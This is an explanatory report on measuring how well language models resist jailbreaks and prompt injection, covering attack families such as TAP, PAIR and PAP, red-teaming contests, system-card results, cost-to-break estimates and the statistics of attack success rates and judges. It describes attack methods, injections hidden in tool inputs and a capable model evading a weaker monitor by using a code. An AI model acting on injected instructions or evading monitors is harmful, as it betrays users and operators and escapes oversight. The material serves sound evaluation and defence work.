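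### Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Models released in 2026 resist many old attacks without an added defence. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. There were four families of attack:

- TAP grows a tree of rewritten requests. An attacking model develops the branches that get the best responses and drops the rest.
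- PAIR reads each refusal and rewrites the request to get past it.
- PAP rewrites each request once, using a persuasive technique such as an appeal to authority, and does not react to the reply.
- h4rm3l applies six fixed changes, including encoding the request, splitting it up and placing it in a role-play template.

During the attacks, an automated scorer flagged apparent successes. The study's first version then sent these to three judge models and required two to agree, but one judge approved nearly everything. The latest version uses five judges and requires four to agree, which lowered TAP's success rate against Opus 4.8 from 11.5% to 8.5%. These are the rates under the stricter rule:

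| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (adaptive) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (adaptive, partial coverage) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| PAP (one new rewrite) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| h4rm3l (fixed changes) | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

A test that used only the fixed changes would have made Opus 4.8 look almost immune. The h4rm3l and TAP results use different units, because h4rm3l's rate counts each of the six changes as a separate attempt, whereas one TAP attempt can include many messages. But even if every h4rm3l success had involved a different request, the changes would have worked on only about 1% of the requests.

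The results for Fable 5.1 complicate Franco's conclusion that adaptive attacks decisively beat static ones. PAP did nearly as well as TAP against that model, even though PAP gets no feedback. Fixed formulas that developers have had years to train against clearly do badly here, but a newly written request can succeed without adapting to the model's replies.

The rise in PAP's success rate from 0.4% on Fable 5 to 7.6% on Fable 5.1 is less certain than it looks in the table, because Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker should also have made TAP more effective in every category, but TAP's success rate on child-safety requests roughly halved. Franco therefore trusts the direction of the overall change more than its size.

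Fable 5's low attack success rates are also partly due to how often it returned no text. It returned some text for only 56% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attempts that got an answer, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%.

All the rates are probably too low for the attacks tested, because the judges saw only what the first scorer had flagged. The rates also apply to the models without the filters and monitoring that a product might add.

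### How much an attacker learns from the replies

An attacker who keeps trying can make more attempts than a fixed list allows and can learn from the replies. Bayoumi and colleagues first ran 300 HarmBench requests once each against several defences on Qwen, then gave a small attacking model up to ten attempts per request and let it read every reply. Without a defence, the attacking model's success rate was 74.3%, compared with 34.0% for the fixed requests. Against the strongest defence, which strengthens the prompt and has the model check its own answer, the rates were 45.0% for the attacking model and 9.7% for the fixed requests.

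On a sample of 100 requests, the researchers hid the replies and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded on 70 requests, compared with 72 when it could read the replies. Against the strongest defence, it succeeded on 41 without the replies and 48 with them. Most of the gain therefore came from trying again with new wording.

This may not hold for stronger attackers or more elaborate defences. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker made little progress at first against Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden test phrase to detect injections. Midway through training, it found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence. An attacker who ignored the system's replies would have had no reason to build on those partial successes.

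Fixed tests can also mislead people about which of two defences is better. On Llama 3.1 8B, Bayoumi and colleagues compared spotlighting with a self-reminder, a note after the user's message that tells the model to decline harmful requests. The fixed requests succeeded 7.0% of the time against spotlighting and 8.0% against the self-reminder, too close to separate the two. With ten attempts, the attacker beat spotlighting 31.3% of the time and the self-reminder 16.3% of the time.

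### Whether such attackers are realistic

Few of the insurer's customers would train a language model to attack its assistant. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and when they attacked filters, their search used each filter's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally get. Ma and colleagues call this a valuable worst-case test but object that people often guided the attacks, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

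Some developers therefore confine their claims to fixed attacks. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence for agents and treats robustness to adaptive attackers as a separate, open question. Its developers tried an adaptive attack program, but for most combinations of model and defence, the program never found a partial success to build on. They did not treat this as support for their defence, because a failed search is "not evidence of adaptive robustness".

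Nasr and colleagues answer the objection with a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for cryptography in 1883, that the designer of a system should assume the enemy knows how it works. They make a similar case for giving the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Some security, such as encryption, does depend on the resources an attack requires, but breaking good encryption would take more computing power than anyone has. A defence that can be broken in 24 hours on a rented cluster doesn't offer comparable protection.

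This reply is convincing when an operator promises that nobody can obtain a document. It is less useful to an operator who wants to know what an ordinary attacker could achieve, so Ma and colleagues built an attack that needs fewer resources. Their program has six rounds to improve an injection, and it receives only each version's success rate, not which defence is in use.

Even this attacker did much better than a fixed template against some defences. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every template attack, but the adaptive program succeeded 28.0% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the program succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several defences on two small models, with adaptive attacks raising the success rate by an average of 15.8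 percentage points.

The dispute is thus mostly about the attacker's resources. An attacker with limited resources breaks fewer systems than one with unlimited resources, but can still go beyond a published list of attacks. Even a customer with 20 messages can reword a request after a refusal.

### What a fixed list is still good for

A fixed list is good for catching known failures that return. Suppose the insurer's testers find 30 requests that make the assistant reveal its system prompt, and the developers fix all 30 failures. A month later, the insurer switches to a new version of the language model. Replaying the 30 requests takes minutes, and if four of them work again, the testers know that the switch has undone part of the fix.

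Such checks matter because a newer model is not always safer, as the rise in persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 suggests. A fixed list makes versions easier to compare, since an adaptive attack may do better on one version just through a lucky search. The replies still vary by chance, so testers need to send each request several times.

Shared lists also give researchers a common starting point. CAISI considers public test frameworks an important foundation for security research, as long as people keep extending them, and its staff added new kinds of attack to AgentDojo. Researchers can also use a list of popular attacks to estimate the danger from people who copy attacks they find online. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful in practice against such unsophisticated attackers, though their own attacks got past every filter they tested.

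If the insurer's developers train the assistant on the exact wording of the 30 requests, it may pass the test only because it has learned those wordings. Testers can check for this by writing new versions of each request and keeping them from the developers until the repair is finished.

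## Frontier models measured by attempts, hours and cost to break

Because nobody can measure a commercial language model's adversarial risk exactly, testers report how often attackers succeed within a given number of attempts, how many hours an expert needs to find a working method, or how much it would cost to search for one. These figures depend on who attacked and how, as well as on the model.

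### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, for a share of $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the 44 scenarios. In each one, a model worked as an agent with simulated tools and a set of policies. One agent was a clerk with access to 100 patients' medical records, and the attacker had to extract another patient's information. Another sold insulin under a legal maximum of $35 a vial, and the attacker had to make it charge at least $350. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. An automated judge ruled on each submission, and government experts were available to settle appeals.

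More than 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and attackers broke every model in every scenario. Instructions hidden in material the agent read, such as a log file, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for messages typed directly to the agent. Confidentiality rules were the easiest to break, with success rates of 29.8% for hidden instructions and 7.8% for typed ones. One likely reason these rates are higher than 3.4% is that Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions, and a session may contain several attempts.

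The researchers then turned the best attacks into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. They filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each pairing of model and scenario, 4,700 in all. They replayed these on 19 models, and a single query succeeded in between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, the success rate was close to 100% for most models, and within 100 queries most models had failed in nearly every scenario. These rates are much higher than the contest's, which include failed attempts, because every attack in the benchmark had already worked on some model. The benchmark rates therefore measure how well successful attacks carry over to other models.

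A follow-up contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), set a harder task. Participants had to plant text that made an agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. For example, the text had to make an email assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

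The share of attempts in which attacks succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 still failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini did so in all 37. Participants could see the reply to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, so the overall success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission.

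Dziemian and colleagues also replayed some of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who collected attacks only from weak models could wrongly conclude that a strong model was immune. Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally beaten, so one success does not show that an attack is reliable.

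These contests gave attackers some advantages and took others away. In the second one, participants could read the whole conversation before their planted text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would seldom know. But the agent had only one turn to act, so attackers could not build up to a request over several messages. A few skilled people also strongly influenced the results. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. Together, they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

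### Repeated attempts against Claude Opus 4.5

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes results from Gray Swan, which tested the model with ART attacks that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

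These figures rise more slowly than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. With a chance p per attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rate after 100 attempts was 36 points lower.

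The simplest explanation is that some targets are much easier to break than others. Extra attempts add little against an easy target, which will probably fall early, or against a target that none of the attacks can break. An average over both kinds must therefore rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The last two rows of this table show invented mixtures of easy and hard targets:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
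|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's results | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | – |
| Every target has a 4.7% chance of failing per attempt | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| 63% of targets have a 7.5% chance, the rest none | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |
| 59% of targets have a 7.9% chance, the rest 0.1% | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 85% |

Both mixtures match the published results to within about half a percentage point, but their predictions for 1,000 attempts differ by 22 points. In one, more than a third of the targets are completely safe from these attacks, while in the other, enough attempts will break any target. The three published rates aren't enough to tell which mixture is closer to the truth, so they shouldn't be used to predict the result of a longer attack.

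Differences between attacks may also contribute, but only if the attempts against a target resemble each other. Ten rewordings of one idea, for example, will tend to fail together. If each attempt is instead drawn independently at random from a varied pool, every attempt has the same average chance against that target, and the formula still holds for it. An attacker who learns from the replies could do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts would be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. The attacks in this test came from an existing collection, so they could not improve in that way.

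Differences between targets matter to an operator such as the insurer, which has only one system prompt to protect. Suppose the third row of the table is right. An attacker with 100 attempts will then almost certainly break the insurer's assistant if it is one of the easier targets, and will never break it otherwise. The 63% is an average over many targets, so the insurer can find out which kind it has only by attacking its own assistant.

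### What the system-card figures cover

In July 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 replaced ART with a newer benchmark, because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score on ART for several releases. The new one contains 1,130 attacks from a later round of the indirect-injection contest, with 28 new scenarios that involve coding, operating a computer and using other tools. These are the chances that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

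| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt against Sol had an equal and independent chance of success, the success rate after 15 attempts would be about 38%. That is nearly twice the actual rate, so Sol's failures also cluster.

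Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included such safeguards. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not comparable, because participants had attacked that model in the contest that supplied the attacks. The benchmark is a fixed list of attacks that people had developed against other models, so a new attack developed against Opus 5 might succeed more often.

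Anthropic also used attackers that revise their methods. For coding and computer use, it used Shade, an automated red-teaming tool from Gray Swan. For web browsing, it used attacks by professional red-teamers. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
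| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

The computer-use row is an extreme case of unequal targets. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, that many successes would have broken about nine of the 14. Attacks on the one broken scenario succeeded about 7.5% of the time, so the overall success rate of 0.54% greatly understates its vulnerability.

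The safeguards differ between rows. In coding and computer use, they are probes, which inspect tool results and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The browsing test used auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic ran that test in its product Claude Cowork, where at least the probes are always on, so the 3.70% describes a setup that no Cowork customer has. The 0% applies only to customers who use auto mode. Neither figure gives the rate with probes alone.

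The attackers also differ. Gray Swan's tool was refined directly on the computer-use scenarios, but for coding it was refined on earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5. An attacker refined on Opus 5 might find more failures in coding.

A stronger attacker can also make a newer model look worse. In the Opus 4.5 card, Shade succeeded within 200 attempts in 10% of coding scenarios when the model used extended thinking, and in no computer-use scenarios. The corresponding figures for Opus 5 are 33% and 7%. Shade improves over time, so the increase does not show that Opus 5 is weaker. It is safer to compare Opus 5 with a model in the same card, such as Opus 4.8, which failed in 23 of the 40 coding scenarios (57.5%) and seven of the 14 computer-use scenarios (50%).

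Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. However, it refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model in the comparison when tested without Anthropic's production safeguards. Resisting an outsider's hidden instructions and refusing a user's harmful request are separate abilities, so one can improve while the other gets worse.

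Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, came out in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for access to Mythos. A jailbreak rate for one would therefore be a poor guide to the other's in those two fields.

System cards do not all contain comparable figures. VentureBeat reports that in Promptfoo's independent tests of GPT-5.2, the jailbreak success rate rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% when the attack could continue over several turns. OpenAI's own card for the model had no equivalent measurement.

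### Hours of expert work

An attack success rate gives little information about how hard the attackers worked. UK AISI therefore also records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of malicious requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests related to biological misuse. The experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes and needed over seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The two attacks were about equally effective.

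The increase is real, but the two times cover different kinds of work. Against the earlier system, the experts looked up a publicly known weakness and used it, so their time does not include discovering it. Against the later system, they had to invent a new method. If that method became public and the developer did not fix the weakness, the time to break the later system might also fall to minutes.

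Seven hours is also how long a practised team took, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It adds that a high compliance rate does not show how much danger results, because the measure does not check whether the answers are accurate or a novice could use them. Xander Davies, who works on these tests at UK AISI, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Davies also describes attackers developing more sophisticated methods whenever defences improve. If the team had become more skilled between the two tests, the 40-fold increase would understate how much the defences had improved.

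One pair of systems cannot establish a general trend, and UK AISI chose an area in which developers had made a special effort. Its experts have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested, some with basic, widely available methods. Progress has been especially limited for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can switch off external filters and cheaply undo the model's refusal training.

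### The cost of an automated search

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. In July 2026 its researchers divided known jailbreaks into basic components and wrote a program that recombined them into new attacks. They ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, with requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the estimated cost of finding one with this program:

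| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for an attack that worked in every domain, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, over $14,000 |

Finding a working attack cost $58, whereas the $14,000 figure comes from a search that found nothing, so it is only a lower limit for attackers who search the same way. Someone with a better idea might spend much less. FAR.AI held back some attacks, and its main estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

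The low figures are harder to discount, because some of the components that worked came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI estimates anyone could find them in about 15 minutes. An attacker can also choose which model to use, so the strong safeguards on Fable 5 offer little protection if Grok 4.5 contains the same dangerous information and costs $58 to break.

A model with no known universal jailbreak may still answer some harmful requests. Franco's adaptive attack, which is developed separately for each request, succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5. FAR.AI's measure does not count a method that works on only a few requests. That exclusion is reasonable if the concern is someone who needs help with every step of building a weapon, but the measure would miss an attacker who needs only one answer.

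A model that strongly resists jailbreaks can still be vulnerable to injected instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models FAR.AI could not break, but injection attacks in the benchmark Anthropic chose succeeded against it ten times as often as against Opus 5. An operator whose assistant reads customers' documents would learn more about the risk of injection from the benchmark than from the dollar estimate.

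### Whether more capable models are harder to break

Capability only weakly predicted robustness to attack in two contests. UK AISI compared the robustness of the models in the 2025 contest with their scores on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Dziemian and colleagues made the same comparison for the 13 models in the later contest and found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA score and attack success rate (R² of about 0.10). More capable models were slightly harder to attack on average, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.3).

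With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong benefit from capability or with a slight disadvantage. They do show that a science score predicts a particular model's robustness poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Zou and colleagues also found very different attack success rates for o3-mini and o4-mini, which had comparable capabilities. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o, but not correspondingly more robust.

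Among one developer's models, the more capable ones are often more robust. In the later contest, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.5, which did better than the smaller Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 variants, was also the hardest to attack. Mythos 5 is a large exception. Anthropic designed the Mythos line for the most difficult technical work, but in web browsing tests without safeguards, red-teamers' injections succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5.

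Letting a model reason for longer does not reliably make it more robust to attacks. Zou and colleagues found that it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but had almost no effect on o3-mini. For Opus 4.8, extended thinking lowered the attack success rate from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in web browsing.

Davies argues that safeguards have improved mainly because developers invested in them, for example by training models to resist attacks and adding classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Davies accepts that more capable models tend to be a little more robust, but considers this effect small compared with the 40-fold increase in attack time. The two measurements are not directly comparable, because the capability effect concerns agents that break their rules and the attack time concerns jailbreaks for biological misuse.

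Davies's better evidence is that the UK AISI team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm. General capability cannot explain the difference, because the model was equally capable in both tests. Investment in safeguards may not explain all of it, since a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend without blocking ordinary customers, as UK AISI notes. But some safeguards, such as a separate monitoring model, cover only one category, so they protect the model only in the categories for which its developer has installed them.

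Greater capability can help an attacker if the safeguards do not improve with it. UK AISI gives the example of an attacker who communicates with a model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot interpret. The capable model can answer a harmful request without the monitor detecting it.

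## What a successful attack proves and what a failed one does not

Suppose one of the insurer's testers gets the assistant to print its system prompt, then repeats the attack in a new conversation and gets the same text. The insurer now knows that its confidentiality rule can fail. If the next hundred attempts did not work, that would suggest the attack is unreliable, but the rule would still have failed. If the tester instead tries for a week without success, the insurer learns only that this person's methods did not work that week, and a different tester might still succeed.

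Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft describe red-teaming used to find examples of bad behaviour as a type of "existence proof". Repeating the attack guards against false alarms, such as an assistant inventing a plausible system prompt. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs calculates that if a testing procedure mistakenly reports a repeatable success 1% of the time, such a report is up to 100 times as likely to come from a system that can fail as from one that cannot. When failures are rare, a search that finds none is almost equally likely with either system, so it does little to tell them apart.

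### No failures in 520 trials

Failed attempts do provide evidence about how often a system fails, as long as they are independent trials. AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests that many jailbreak researchers reuse, has 520 entries. Suppose a system refuses all 520. If its true failure rate on such requests is p, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

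(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded from 2.996. For 520 trials, the exact formula gives 0.57%, or about one in 174.

Statisticians call the approximation 3/n the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has performed an operation 60 times without a complication can rule out only complication rates above about 5%.

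A limit of 0.57% still allows for a system that fails once in 1,000 trials. Such a system has a 59% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of passing all 520, so the test would miss the flaw more often than not. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 trials, and below 1% takes 4,603. The largest of the eight test collections that Kaur examined has 2,100. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 trials, even getting below 5% takes about 300,000.

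Evaluators seldom report such limits. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of tests passed or failed, typically without a confidence interval. A reader who sees a failure rate of 0% has to work out the upper limit on the true rate.

The upper limit is also not the best estimate of the failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend combining a clean result with prior knowledge, and warn that a deliberately cautious limit can backfire when used in a later decision. If the previous version of the insurer's assistant regularly leaked its prompt, 50 clean trials of the new version should reassure the insurer less than the same result from a system with a good record.

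### Which inputs the limit covers

The limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If the insurer's assistant passes 520 leak requests copied from a public list, the 0.57% limit applies to requests like those on the list. As the support argument implies, it does not limit the failure rate on different requests that an attacker writes.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages from a large collection of chatbot conversations. Requests within the benchmarks scored 0.19 with each other on a measure of similarity in meaning, but only 0.055 with the real messages. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

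The limit also assumes independent trials, but many benchmarks contain families of similar requests. If each family has m requests and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 requests count as about 274 independent ones. The upper limit then rises to roughly 1.1%. Kaur treats this calculation as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that handles the correlation directly.

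Repeated sampling can also make it unclear what a rate measures. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported in Claude 2's model card that four prompts, or 1.2%, had led to harmful behaviour. It did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, which would be a better guide to what users will encounter.

### When a clean test is strong evidence

Kaur agrees with many criticisms of safety benchmarks but rejects the conclusion that they are nearly worthless. To measure how informative a clean result is, Kaur compares a system with failure rate p to one that fails half as often. The clean result is less likely with the riskier system, by a factor of

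[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

For failure rates of 1% and 0.5% and 520 trials, this is 0.073, so the clean result is about 14 times as likely with the safer system. The same method gives the odds for other rates, and for a test with exactly one failure:

| Failure rates compared | No failures in 520 trials | One failure in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the safer system | 6.8 to 1 for the safer system |
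| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 to 1 for the safer system | 1.2 to 1 for the riskier system |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the safer system | 1.5 to 1 for the riskier system |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the safer system | 1.9 to 1 for the riskier system |

A test that finds no failures is strong evidence against common failures. A system that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without failing. The test is very weak evidence against rare failures, because a system that rarely fails and one that never fails would both probably pass.

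Kaur concludes that for 520 trials, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the higher of the two rates is above 0.13%. This is correct about the strength of the evidence, but in the first row of the table both results favour the safer system. A system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 trials, so one failure is fewer than expected. The two results favour different systems only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%. Whatever the odds, a single repeatable failure proves that the system can fail.

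### Why a whole campaign counts as one trial

Each message in an adaptive attack depends on earlier replies, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 messages. A second trial starts again with a different person or random seed and no information from the first.

Suppose five of the insurer's testers each run a separate campaign of 20 messages, and all five campaigns fail. With n = 5, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45% on the success rate of such campaigns. If the testers wrongly counted their 100 messages as 100 trials, they would report a limit of 3%.

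A few campaigns can still provide strong evidence if they usually break weak systems and rarely break strong ones. Kaur writes q₁ for the chance that a campaign succeeds against a system whose risk is unacceptable, and q₀ for the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unacceptable by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, this is one-ninth. A fixed test would need about 4,400 trials without a failure to provide as much evidence for choosing between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if q₀ is 85%, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one does when q₀ is 10%, and if q₀ is 90%, they provide none. Kaur made up these percentages to show how the formula works.

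Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, a system that the testers' employer already knows can be broken. For example, the insurer could give its testers an old version of the assistant that is known to leak, without telling them which version they are attacking. If most of them break the old version and none breaks the new one, their failure is good evidence that the new one is stronger. If they break neither, the result is mostly evidence about the testers' ability. Researchers had the same problem when they tested defences for GPT-5 Mini with a fixed template that never succeeded against the model, even with no added defence. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

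The control needs to resemble the real target. If the old assistant's weakness is unusually easy to find, success against it will make the testers seem better at finding other weaknesses than they are. The control will also be misleading if the real model behaves more carefully when it detects a test. Measuring q₀ is even harder, because it requires a system that everyone accepts is safe enough.

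### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability that an attacker achieves a goal drawn from a stated set under stated conditions. Comparing two ASRs is sound if both measurements use the same set of goals, the same attacker access and resources, the same rule for combining attempts, and a judge that is valid for both. Larger samples do not help if one of these conditions fails.

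The requests used in an attack need checking because some lists of harmful requests contain harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. One was a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such a list may mean only that a model answers reasonable questions.

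The rule for combining attempts can have an even larger effect. In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to choose text to add to the request. But their method sampled 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising, while GCG used one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the 58-point gap does not show which method is better.

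The same system can have very different ASRs under the two rules. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests to a model. At a low randomness setting, 20 of them always succeed and the other 80 never do. At a higher setting, every request succeeds 20% of the time. With one reply per request, the ASR is about 20% at both settings. If the tester instead counts a request as successful when any of 49 replies succeeds, the ASR is still 20% at the low setting but almost 100% at the high one.

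Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in two Llama 2 models. With one reply per request, the ASR stayed near 20% at most settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with randomness. When they repeated plain requests, without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a very high randomness setting, at least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison of jailbreaks, the best of 17 methods scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent power of some jailbreaks comes from repetition.

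### How judges distort the results

Errors by the judge can make equally safe systems look different. If the true success rate is a, the judge recognises a share c of real successes, and it wrongly accepts a share f of failed attacks, then on average

reported ASR = c × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on two systems. On the first, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures, so the reported attack success rate (ASR) is 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 30% of failures, so the reported ASR is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so its overall accuracy would not reveal that the difference in ASR comes from its errors.

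Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found that judges can even disagree about which of two models is weaker. They attacked two Llama models with GCG and gave the same 1,040 replies to eight automated judges that earlier researchers had used. Six of the judges put the models within one percentage point of each other. The other two did not:

| Judge | ASR on Llama 2 | ASR on Llama 3 |
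|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the annotator found on Llama 3, mostly replies to requests for fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged many refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the difference between the models under OpenAI's tool was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study's first author alone assigned the human labels, so they are useful for comparison but not definitive.

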